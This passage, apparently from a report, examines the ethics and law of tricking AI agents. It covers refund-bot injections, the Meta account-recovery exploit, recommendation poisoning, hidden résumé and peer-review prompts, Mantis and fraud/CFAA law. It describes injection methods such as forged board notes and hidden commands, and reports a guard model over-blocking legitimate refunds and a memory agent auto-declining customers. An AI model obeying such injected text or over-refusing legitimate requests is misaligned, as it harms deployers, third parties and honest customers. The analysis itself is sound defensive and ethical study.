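Companies that lose money to tricks will usually tighten their checks, and how much that hurts other customers depends on the check. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two checks. One of them, Policy-Guard, is a second language model that reads the conversation and approves or blocks each action the agent proposes. It cut forbidden and unauthorised acts from 17.3% of attacks to 6.6%, but it also blocked at least one action in 24.7% of honest chats. Many of those blocks were reasonable, for instance because the agent hadn't yet asked the customer to confirm,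 but in 8.1% of honest chats the guard never approved an action that the policy allowed. In one of these chats, the customer's profile showed that the shop had already approved her refund, but the guard blocked the payment three times and the agent passed her to a human.

The tradeoff looks poor for the invented retailer. Cutting unauthorised acts by that proportion would stop about 1,850 of the 3,000 bad payouts and save roughly $148,000. If 100,000 honest customers ask for refunds in the same month, the guard would wrongly hold up about 8,100 of them, or more than four for every bad payout it prevents.

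The other check, Tool-Guard, is much better for honest customers. It uses fixed rules to compare each proposed action with the shop's records, and it never blocked an authorised action in the tests. Unauthorised acts still fell to 8.4%. But it can't read the conversation, so it misses violations that only the conversation reveals, and someone has to write the rules by hand. A retailer with a clear refund policy could probably protect itself this way without treating every customer as a suspect, though it's unclear whether most retailers will make the effort.

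Suspicion can also build up without anybody deciding on it. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep a memory of earlier cases, includes the risk that an agent picks up forum claims that customers with high return rates are trying to exploit shops, and turns them into a rule that declines such customers automatically. A rule like that might be why the customer in the second of the six cases was refused a refund. If so, other people's tricks are part of the reason she now wants to use one.

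### Other people's accounts

Tricking a company's AI system can harm the company's users even when nothing is taken from the company. In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could help people recover their accounts. According to Krebs on Security (2026), instructions for getting the assistant to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts began circulating on Telegram on May 31. Hackers took over the Obama White House account and that of a senior official in the US Space Force. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* also names the cosmetics chain Sephora. Cawley (2026), in *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI*, puts the total number of accounts taken over in the tens of thousands.

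According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, more users reported losing their accounts the day after Meta said it had fixed the problem. The hackers were advertising stolen account names for sale.

The trick was about as simple as the one in the Chevrolet incident, but it did far more damage because this bot could act on things that belonged to third parties, and did. A cap on refunds doesn't help someone who has lost an account. An assistant also can't assume that a request about a customer-service bot affects only the user and the company. Several of the scripts that Zhang calls "profit-seeking" include requests for a hotel guest's phone number or a patient's medical records.

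### Poisoned recommendations

In the fourth case, the product page, shoppers and rival sellers bear the loss. Microsoft (2026) found companies already doing something similar, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Many websites now have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the reader's own chatbot with a request already filled in. On some sites, that request also tells the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. If the chatbot has a memory feature and obeys, it stores the instruction, which can influence answers weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button.

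Over 60 days its researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. The count covers only links found in email traffic, so there are presumably more. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software lets a website owner add such a button with almost no technical skill.

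Microsoft counted attempts to manipulate chatbots but didn't measure their effects. Its study therefore shows that ordinary companies are willing to try this, but not how much it harms consumers. Microsoft says the attempts' effectiveness varied between chatbots and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. Its examples of harm, such as a small firm that puts its reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned chatbot's advice, are hypothetical.

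Bad recommendations can be expensive for shoppers, whatever causes them. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. The article gives no evidence that the sites used hidden instructions, but the test does show that when untrustworthy material gets into a chatbot's sources, the chatbot often passes it on as advice.

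Requests like the seller's can also affect more people than requests about refunds. A message to a refund bot produces at most one refund, while text on a product page may influence every shopping agent that reads it, so one answer from an assistant could affect thousands of purchases. The shoppers can't easily protect themselves, because they use the agent to avoid reading all those pages. Hidden text in a résumé has a more limited effect, since it changes one ranking at a time, but the loss still falls on people who had no say.

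### Whether the company accepted the risk

A company that puts an easily tricked bot in charge of its money can seem responsible for its own losses. Budgeting for trickery isn't agreeing to it, but the objection doesn't have to rely on consent. The company chose the bot because it was cheaper than staff, and it knew or should have known about prompt injection. It could have capped payouts or checked them against its records, as Tool-Guard does. On this view, the loss is a running cost of the company's decision, and an assistant has no duty to keep that cost down.

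Much of this is right about who should pay. If a bot gives away $240,000, it seems fair for the company to absorb the loss rather than pass it on to customers through slower refunds. But that doesn't give other people permission to cause the loss. Some deployers also deserve more blame than others. Meta could afford to test its support bot thoroughly, but a single car dealership that buys a chatbot from a supplier probably knows little about what users can talk the underlying model into doing.

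The objection fails altogether for people outside the company, whose property a reckless deployer often puts at risk. The owners of the Instagram accounts didn't choose Meta's support bot, and the shopper whose chatbot has a planted preference didn't accept any risk on the seller's behalf.

In one real case, the deployer accepted the risk of manipulation. In 2025 Anthropic's red team, the staff who look for weaknesses in its models, set up an AI-run vending kiosk with the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism. One of the journalists trying to break it produced forged company documents, including notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended all for-profit sales, and the agent made everything free, according to To Vima. The kiosk lost more than $1,000 in three weeks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*. The forgery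 would have been fraud against an ordinary shopkeeper, but here the deployer had invited the attempt to see what would happen.

Weak safeguards still matter when an assistant judges how much harm is likely. If a retailer's bot can give away no more than $10 in goodwill credit, a successful trick costs the retailer at most $10. If the bot can change the email address on a stranger's account, the assistant has much more reason to refuse, and more still if the bot is easy to fool.

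## Manipulation as consumer self-help

When a trick makes a retailer pay $80 that it already owed, the retailer loses nothing it had a right to keep. The best argument for helping users to trick AI agents starts from there. *Self-help* means securing what you are owed by your own action, without a court, a regulator or the other side's consent. Someone who walks into a neighbour's garden to take back a borrowed ladder is doing this, and a customer who tricks a refund bot into paying a genuine debt could say she is too. Her argument needs five premises:

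1. The deployer owes the user something, or treats them unfairly.
2. The proper routes have failed or are out of reach.
3. The trick obtains no more than the deployer owes.
4. The cost falls on whoever did the wrong.
5. The practice would be tolerable if everybody in the same position followed it.

If all five are true, it seems fine for the user to go ahead. An assistant needs a bit more before it helps, because it usually has only the user's word that the debt exists and that nothing else has worked.

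### How hard it is to reach a person

The complaint that companies hide behind their bots has some official support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), found that most businesses now rely on chatbots as their main way of dealing with consumers' concerns. The committee credits the bots with quick, cheap answers to routine questions, but says the endless loop of automated replies it calls "chatbot purgatory" is especially harmful to people with disputed transactions, debts or healthcare problems. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, goes further, arguing that most large firms don't intend customer service to serve customers at all. That is an opinion about motives, and the self-help argument doesn't depend on it, because a customer who can't get through is stuck whether or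 not anyone planned it.

There is better data on health insurance. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's private Medicare plans refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while the insurer was automating parts of its reviews. The timing doesn't prove that the software caused the rise. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of refusals by all private Medicare plans in 2023, and that insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. People presumably appeal when their case is strong, so this doesn't show that four in five of all refusals were wrong, but many patients who never appealed probably had a good claim.

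*Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed employers who used software to filter job applicants, and 88% agreed that the process screened out qualified high-skilled candidates who didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. Language models have since taken over much of the screening, and the newer tools may be fairer. In *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), the recruiting consultant Mike Peditto argues that a model that assesses the whole résumé won't reject someone for using the wrong keyword.

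Legislators have begun to respond. California's AB 1609 requires large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request, or to book an appointment. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 28 September. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) adds that the appointment must fall within one business day and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* explains that the bill covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue and sets penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones. It also explains that only a public prosecutor can enforce the bill, so a customer left waiting can't sue under it.

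Spain's new customer service law bans fully automated service and lets customers ask for a human, according to the consultancy Management Solutions. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to the law firm Garrigues. The law blog Inside Privacy noted that EU consumers had no such right across all sectors, but *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026) reported in July that they would soon get one. New York City has proposed similar rules, according to *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026).

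The EU's data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention when a machine alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. That could cover a rejected job application, but probably not a routine purchase such as a coat. Since 2025, California has required that a licensed clinician, not an algorithm, make any health plan's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

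A right to talk to a person doesn't guarantee a refund, since the person may also refuse. But a customer who can reach a person in 15 minutes will find it much harder to argue that she had to trick the bot.

### The two refunds

None of the premises holds for the undeserved refund. The retailer hasn't wronged the customer and owes her nothing for a coat she wore all winter, but it would bear the cost of the refund. The proper route hasn't failed, because the bot gave her the right answer. If everyone did what she wants to do, shops would stop accepting returns. Even if the retailer overcharges or treats its staff badly, that doesn't entitle her to the price of this coat.

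The refused refund is harder. Here the customer returned a faulty coat on time and the bot keeps refusing to pay.

One objection is that the customer is judging her own case when she decides that she is owed money. John Locke thought that people's partiality in their own disputes was a main reason to have governments, and a customer who has worn out a coat can sincerely believe that it was badly made. A defender of self-help can answer by limiting the argument to debts that documents prove. This customer has a receipt, a tracking number for the return and the retailer's written terms, so her partiality hardly matters. But this limit also weakens the case for manipulation, because the better her documents are, the more likely a human at the company or her bank would pay her without any trick.

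So a lot depends on whether she has another way to get her money back. People who say they've tried everything have often tried only the bot. One reply is that a remedy is unavailable in practice if using it costs more than it recovers, and it isn't sensible to take a day off work to sue for $80. That's a good reply about courts, but it doesn't apply well to card disputes, which take a few minutes. As described, the case doesn't satisfy this premise. It would if she had paid by bank transfer, couldn't reach any human staff at the shop and had received no answer to her letters.

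The amount is less of a problem, because a coat has a price and she can ask for exactly that. One might object that she can't control what a trick produces, and that she has a right to the money but not to a false entry in the company's records, like the one about the sofa in TACT-Bench. Still, a refund is about the easiest thing to keep in proportion. It is much harder to say what the right amount of favour from a résumé screener would be.

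The $80 comes from the company that owes it, but companies respond to tricks with stricter checks, which delay honest customers. A defender of the trick can say that this is the company's fault, since it could have repaired the bot and paid its debts instead. That seems right about blame, but honest customers still wait longer for their refunds. The objection only has force if many people use such tricks, because one trick for $80 won't change a company's policy.

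If everyone with a genuine unpaid refund tricked the retailer's bot, retailers would end up paying what they owed, which sounds tolerable and perhaps better than the present. But people who merely believe or pretend that they have a claim would do the same. A customer can say she knows her claim is genuine, but her assistant can't. It can ask for the order date and a photograph of the fault, but a customer with a worn coat and no valid claim can supply both. The argument can therefore justify a particular customer in tricking a particular bot, but it gives the assistant much less reason to help everyone who tells the same story.

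### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants have done this, sometimes with an assistant's help. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times report, describes a recent graduate who applied for about 60 psychology jobs and got one interview. At her request, ChatGPT then wrote hidden instructions for her résumé. About 30 applications later, she had six interviews, and one employer hired her.

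If the two résumés were equally effective, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 times. But reporters look for stories like hers, and she may have improved in other ways or applied for different jobs. Another applicant in the same article tried the trick without success.

Estimates of how common the practice is vary widely. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 1,200 American job seekers, and 41% admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters. But the company found such tricks in about 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025, according to The Star. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, though its head of AI solutions told Dodds that the share of all résumés was probably in single digits. Many people in Greenhouse's survey probably understood the question to include ordinary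 keyword stuffing. Otherwise, Greenhouse's two figures would mean that applicants who use hidden text do so in only about one application in 40.

The most careful count is in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang who tested customer-service bots). They examined 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. Over 90% of these contained hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, but no commands. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models did much screening.

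In the dataset with the longer history, the rate rose from 0.6–0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025. The paper's abstract describes the practice as increasing, which fits the estimated number of such résumés in the more recent dataset but not the recent fall in the rate.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that employers can catch hidden text cheaply. Their detector looks for tiny or background-coloured type and asks a language model whether it seems deliberate. This takes about 1.35 seconds and costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. About one in seven flagged résumés was a false alarm, often caused by a decorative template. Even among the rest, some applicants may not have known that their template contained hidden text, as Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* points out. Some recruiters reject anyone they catch, so people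 who never tried to trick anyone can lose a job because others did.

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trick works, which Zhang and colleagues did not. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, they asked two models to rank ten made-up applicants for an IT support job. When all ten had the same experience, adding a command to prefer one of them moved that applicant up about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and a little over two with GPT-4o-mini. An applicant who rises four places pushes four others down one place each.

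They then gave half the applicants ten years' experience and the other half five. With DeepSeek, a command in a less experienced applicant's résumé raised it by 6.5 places on average. If the model otherwise ranked people by experience, those applicants would have come about eighth, so the command took them nearly to the top. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, which seems to understate this result, though commands had much less effect on GPT-4o-mini's rankings. Employers may well use newer models, and recruiters who spoke to Dodds doubt that the trick gets past a modern system or the human who reads the résumé afterwards.

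The experiment also tested what happens as more applicants add the text. In the equally experienced pool, the advantage shrank as use spread, and with DeepSeek it almost disappeared once about 80% of applicants had added it. At that point, applicants need the trick just to avoid falling behind, and the employer has learned nothing more about any of them.

Fame Razak, a consultant who tried using hidden commands, told the New York Times that if recruiters may use AI to screen him, "then surely it's OK for me". Fortune (2025) similarly reports that job seekers may see their use of AI as levelling the playing field. This argument justifies using AI to write a résumé but not hiding commands in it, because hidden commands are unfair to other applicants, who haven't done anything to him. An employer also owes him a fair reading at most, and a command to rate him highly gets him more than that.

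Hidden text that asks only for a human to read the application has a more modest aim. Another applicant, Tom Oliver, said, "You just need that first chance." But a recruiter with 500 applications can't read them all closely, and reading one because of a trick leaves her less time for someone else's.

### Hidden prompts in peer review

In 2025 some scientists used the same technique on the reviewers who recommend whether to accept their papers. Many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to hand the job to a chatbot, but some reviewers do it anyway. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) found 17 papers on the preprint site arXiv, with lead authors at 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for a good review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18. An associate professor at KAIST in South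 Korea who co-wrote one of the papers called the hidden prompt inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI".

This self-help argument is right that where a conference bans AI reviewing, an author is entitled to a human reader. A reviewer who secretly uses a chatbot breaks the rules, and the author has no ordinary way to find out. But the reviewer owes the author an honest reading, not praise. Lin points out that a genuine trap would contain a neutral or plainly absurd instruction, such as one to review a different paper, whereas all the prompts he found favoured the author. A biased review also harms authors competing for the same places, who had no part in the reviewer's misconduct.

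The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ruled that hiding a prompt to get a good review is misconduct even when reviewers aren't allowed to use AI. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. The same statement allows hidden prompts whose only purpose is to detect AI use.

The following year ICML's organisers planted hidden instructions themselves, as *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes. Reviewers on one of two tracks had agreed not to use language models. For each paper, the organisers picked two random phrases from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling any model to include both in its review. Any particular pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being picked, so a review containing both phrases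 had almost certainly come from a model. A person checked every flagged case.

The organisers caught 795 reviews from 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues concede that a reviewer could easily get round the trap, so it probably caught only careless reviewers.

The organisers' text was meant to manipulate the reviewers' chatbots, but it fits the five premises well. The reviewers had broken an explicit promise, ordinary checks were unlikely to reveal this, and the hidden phrases only provided evidence of the breach and did not push the verdict up or down. Its weakness is the harm to others, because rejecting a paper also punishes any co-authors who kept the rules.

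NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also used hidden prompts in 2026, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He had initially rejected a paper because he found a hidden prompt in it and assumed that its authors had planted it, but he reversed his decision after finding prompts in a second paper. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. Both may be right, but Auer's mistake shows that even a neutral trap can hurt an honest author if nobody tells the reviewers who set it.

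### Protecting what you already have

Artists and network defenders also mislead AI systems, to stop others from taking their work or breaking into their networks. Glaze, a tool that Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago presented in 2023, makes small changes to the pixels of an artwork. People hardly notice the changes, but a model trained on the image learns the wrong style, so it is worse at imitating the artist.

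Nightshade, from the same laboratory, alters images to damage the models trained on them. A model trained on its altered pictures of dogs, for example, starts to draw cats when someone asks for a dog. In the laboratory's tests, fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a given prompt. Nightshade's developers propose it as a last defence against scrapers that ignore opt-out requests.

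These tools may not protect artists for long. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that simple steps such as enlarging an image with standard software removed much of the protection that Glaze and similar tools provide.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a defense that uses prompt injection against AI agents that break into computers. The defender sets up decoy services that look easy to attack. When an intruding agent connects to one, the decoy's reply contains an instruction for the agent. In the milder mode, the instruction wastes the agent's time, and in the stronger mode it leads the agent to give the defender access to the attacker's machine. Mantis worked more than 95% of the time in the paper's experiments.

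Most people will find Glaze easier to accept than a trick for getting money out of a refund bot, even a justified one, partly because Glaze affects only those who take the picture, while the customer goes to the retailer's bot and makes it act. A mistake with Glaze also does less harm. If the artist is wrong about her rights, a company that was entitled to her picture gets a less useful copy, but if the customer is wrong about the coat, the retailer loses $80. This difference matters a great deal for an assistant that can't check anyone's story, because a user can gain the price of a coat by lying about a refund but has little to gain by lying to get help protecting a website.

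The customer with the faulty coat could reasonably object that the $80 is hers, so she is also protecting her property. But unlike an artist who alters her own file, she is taking something that another party holds and says she isn't owed, so taking it is justified only if she is right about the dispute.

Defence has limits as a justification. Nightshade can degrade a model for people who never scraped anything, and Shan and colleagues found that the damage spread to related concepts. An intruder may be working through a hijacked computer, in which case Mantis's stronger mode breaks into a victim's machine. Owning the page where the text appears is not enough to justify it either. The seller in the product-page case owns her page, but she wants a sale that the shopper might not otherwise give her. The author who wants to turn scrapers away has a much better case, as long as his text does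 only that. A hidden instruction telling a visiting agent to send him its owner's files would be an attack, even on his own page.

### Honest help

An assistant can do a lot for the customer with the faulty coat without tricking anyone. It can turn her angry paragraph into a claim that gives the order number, the return date, the fault, the relevant sentence of the retailer's policy and the exact amount. If the bot still refuses, the assistant can write a request for a human that cites any rights she has under local law, then a formal complaint, then a dispute with her card issuer. A return without a refund is a standard ground for such a dispute. For a patient, the assistant can draft an appeal that answers the insurer's stated reason for the denial.

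This weakens the self-help argument, which relies on the proper routes being too much trouble for the sum involved. An assistant makes them much less trouble, so someone who wouldn't spend two hours on a claim may well spend five minutes. The low appeal rate that KFF found suggests that many people could benefit.

Applicants have a similar option. Peditto told Dodds that an applicant would have to know the recruiter's criteria in detail to write an effective hidden prompt, and that anyone who knew them could tailor the résumé itself to those criteria.

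Suppose 100 people tell an assistant that a shop owes them $80, and 80 of them are right. If honest letters and disputes recover the money for four in five of those 80, 64 people get paid. A trick that always worked would also pay the other 16, along with the 20 people who have no claim. If a wrongful payout is as bad as an unpaid debt, the trick does more good than harm only when more than five in six of the people asking are right. If honest routes never worked, the threshold would drop to half. The four-in-five rate is borrowed from the insurance appeals and may be far too high for shops, so the example mainly shows how much the result depends on that rate.

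Honest help falls short for some people, and some customers who do everything properly will never get their $80 back. AB 1609 doesn't apply to small companies, and a shop with no staff to answer complaints may ignore even a well-written one. Someone who paid by bank transfer can't dispute a card charge. A patient may need treatment before an appeal is over, although Medicare's private plans must decide urgent appeals within 72 hours.

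Customers stuck with a bot sometimes say they want to cancel their account, because companies tend to put a human on the line for that. This is probably the most defensible trick available to them. It's still a lie, so an assistant that won't lie for its users has to leave it to them. But it only gets the customer a conversation with someone who can read her receipt and still refuse, so if her claim turns out to be wrong, it does far less damage than a forged order from head office.

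## What the law says about tricking an automated agent

Fooling a human clerk with a forged order from head office is ordinary fraud. If a machine reads the order instead, it is less clear that anyone has been deceived. In 1903 an English judge, in *Re London and Globe Finance*, said that to deceive is to "induce a man to believe that a thing is true which is false". That definition does not easily cover a cash machine, which has no beliefs. Prosecutors could sometimes charge theft instead. In 1887 an English court upheld a larceny conviction for using a brass disc to get a cigarette from a vending machine. But theft is hard to apply when a computer credits a bank account, because no existing object changes hands.

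### Fraud without a person to deceive

In England and Wales, lying to a machine can now be fraud. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss. Section 2(5) includes representations submitted to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". This wording clearly covers a refund bot. The Home Office's explanatory notes to the Act (2006) give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, had thought such a provision unnecessary, though it accepted that it wasn't clear whether anyone could make a representation to a machine.

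The Home Office explains that fraud doesn't require an actual gain or loss, so a customer who dishonestly sends the bot a false story commits fraud even if the bot doesn't pay. The maximum sentence is ten years.

The offence still requires a false representation, which means an untrue or misleading statement about facts, law or somebody's state of mind. Claiming to be the retailer's supervisor qualifies. A bare command to disregard the refund policy is harder to classify as a false representation, because a command is neither true nor false. The Act covers implied representations, so a prosecutor could argue that the command implies a false claim to be someone entitled to give orders, but no court seems to have decided the point. A plain lie about a torn lining is therefore easier to prosecute than a hidden command, even though the hidden command is the clearer case of manipulation.

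Germany made computer fraud a separate offence in section 263a of its Criminal Code, which the criminal-law scholar Altenhain traces to an economic crime act of May 1986. According to lecture notes in TU Dresden's *§ 263a StGB*, the law on ordinary fraud had left a gap because only a human being can be deceived or make a mistake. According to the University of Tübingen (2024), section 263a keeps the other elements of fraud but replaces deception and error with influencing the result of a data-processing operation. Someone can do this by writing a program incorrectly, entering incorrect or incomplete data, using data without authority, or otherwise interfering with the process without authority.

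The last of these doesn't mention a false statement, so German law may cover a hidden command more easily than English law does, though this is a guess. In cases about the unauthorised use of data, such as using someone else's bank card, German courts have asked whether the same conduct would have deceived a human doing the machine's job. A human clerk might believe a forged order from head office, but would be unlikely to obey a customer's instruction to forget the refund policy. If courts applied that test here, this part of the law might not cover such an instruction.

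In the United States the nearest equivalent is wire fraud, a scheme to get money or property by false pretences using electronic communications. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) suggests that it could apply to many attacks on AI that cause financial losses, even where the hacking statute doesn't, but the paper doesn't settle what counts as a false pretence to a machine. That question arose in the case of Avraham Eisenberg, who took about $110 million from the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets by inflating the price of a token and borrowing against it. A jury convicted him, but in May 2025 the judge acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors hadn't proved that he made a false representation to the platform, which lent money automatically and had no rule against what he did. A customer who lies to a refund bot would be in a worse position than Eisenberg, because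 she makes an explicit false statement and refund bots usually do have rules.

### Whether typing can be unauthorised access

The central provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by deliberately accessing a computer without permission or going beyond the permission one has. Customers have permission to talk to a retailer's chatbot, so whether tricking it violates this provision depends on what counts as exceeding that permission.

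The Supreme Court gave a partial answer in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had, for money, searched a police database that he was supposed to use only for work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because having a bad reason for entering a part of a system one is allowed to enter doesn't violate the provision. A person violates it by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

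Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, explain why this test is hard to apply to a language model. A court would have to decide whether the box where a user types, the system prompt and the underlying model are separate areas. Some passages in *Van Buren* suggest that a person must *enter* a forbidden area to violate the CFAA. On that reading, talking a chatbot into revealing its system prompt might not be a crime, because the user learns the contents without entering the area where they are kept. Other passages suggest that it is enough to *obtain* off-limits information by any route, in which case the same conversation could be a crime. Albert and colleagues think the case for liability is reasonable but not certain.

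Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that a chatbot's restrictions are code, that deliberately bypassing them is unauthorised access, and that the output counts as information even if the model has just generated it. He relies partly on a comparison with SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers plainly illegal. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposite view. Someone who rephrases a forbidden question hasn't broken through any code or used a false password, so calling this hacking seems a stretch.

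The second view seems stronger for a public chatbot. SQL injection gets commands through a field meant only for data, whereas a chatbot's customers are supposed to type instructions. The chatbot's restrictions are also mostly trained behaviours or sentences in a system prompt. Kilovaty notes Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a "speed bump", and admits that it is hard to apply to generative AI. The law is much clearer when someone uses a stolen password to get into a system and then tricks the chatbot inside, because the first step is already unauthorised access.

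The CFAA fits a refund trick even less well than it fits the theft of a system prompt. The customer wants money, and the bot that pays her uses its own permitted access to the payment system. The CFAA's provision on access with intent to defraud also requires unauthorised access.

Another provision covers intentionally damaging a computer by sending a "program, information, code, or command". It applies regardless of where the system's access limits are, but it requires damage, and a bot that wrongly pays one refund usually still works as before. Albert and colleagues think an injection that disrupts the service, or changes what a system does for other users, is more likely to qualify. They also see a free-speech argument against applying the provision to instructions in plain English. In 2008, the Boston transit authority tried to use it against students planning a talk on how to ride the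 subway free, but the judge favoured a narrower, more technical reading.

With indirect injection, an innocent person's agent fetches the instruction from a web page, so the person who planted it never enters the system. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that such an attack can succeed without anyone technically exceeding their access. Khanna proposes redefining exceeding access to cover these attacks and requiring deployers to take reasonable precautions against injection.

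### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

A lawsuit between two medical AI companies could have clarified much of this. OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in a federal court in Massachusetts in February 2025. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accuses them of trying dozens of times to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, with some attempts attached to ordinary questions about drugs. It also alleges that Mullie registered using the professional identification number of a medical worker in Florida.

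OpenEvidence said that its system prompt was a trade secret. It also claimed violations of the CFAA, its terms of use, unfair-competition law and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It accepted that companies may test each other's products, which it compared to buying a competitor's soda and tasting it. It said prompt injection was more like sneaking onto the competitor's premises to get the recipe.

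Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) replied that the core allegations concerned one 15-minute chat, and that OpenEvidence never alleged the chat had actually revealed the prompt. According to Pathway, the chatbot had kept answering that the question was outside its scope. Pathway also argued that:

- the CFAA doesn't apply to a website anyone can use
- the cost of blocking a competitor's accounts isn't the kind of technical harm the statute covers
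- terms of use can't bind visitors who never had to accept them
- a chat through an ordinary account doesn't break a digital lock

Pathway said that Mullie, a doctor licensed in Canada, didn't have an American identification number, and that OpenEvidence's own engineering lead had posed as a physician to try Pathway's product.

OpenEvidence's best argument under the CFAA may have been the false identification number. The company gave full access only to medical professionals, so using a false number looks more like bypassing an access restriction than asking a cleverly worded question does. But the public could use a limited version without logging in, and Pathway said Mullie could have typed the same questions there. A ruling for OpenEvidence on the false credentials would have done little to clarify whether an ordinary customer may try to trick a public refund bot.

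The court never had to choose, because Doximity, another medical technology company, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence still planned to pursue the allegations in its separate case against Doximity. A similar suit against Veracity Health ended in an agreement within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). On 20 October, Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026) reported that OpenEvidence and Doximity had since settled too. All three disputes have ended, apparently without a ruling on whether prompt injection is unauthorised access.

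There seems to have been no reported prosecution for merely talking a company's chatbot into something, either. The US government may become more interested, however. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, report that an executive order of 2 June told the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. A customer who gets an assistant to write her trick is using AI, but the order matters to her only if the trick was illegal access in the first place. (Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the CFAA.)

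### Bargains with a machine

Sometimes the trick produces a promise instead of a payment, as when the Chevrolet bot agreed to sell a car for a dollar. Companies can't usually disown what a bot says just because no employee approved it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a man booking flights after his grandmother's death that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare later. Air Canada suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the man about C$812, including interest and fees.

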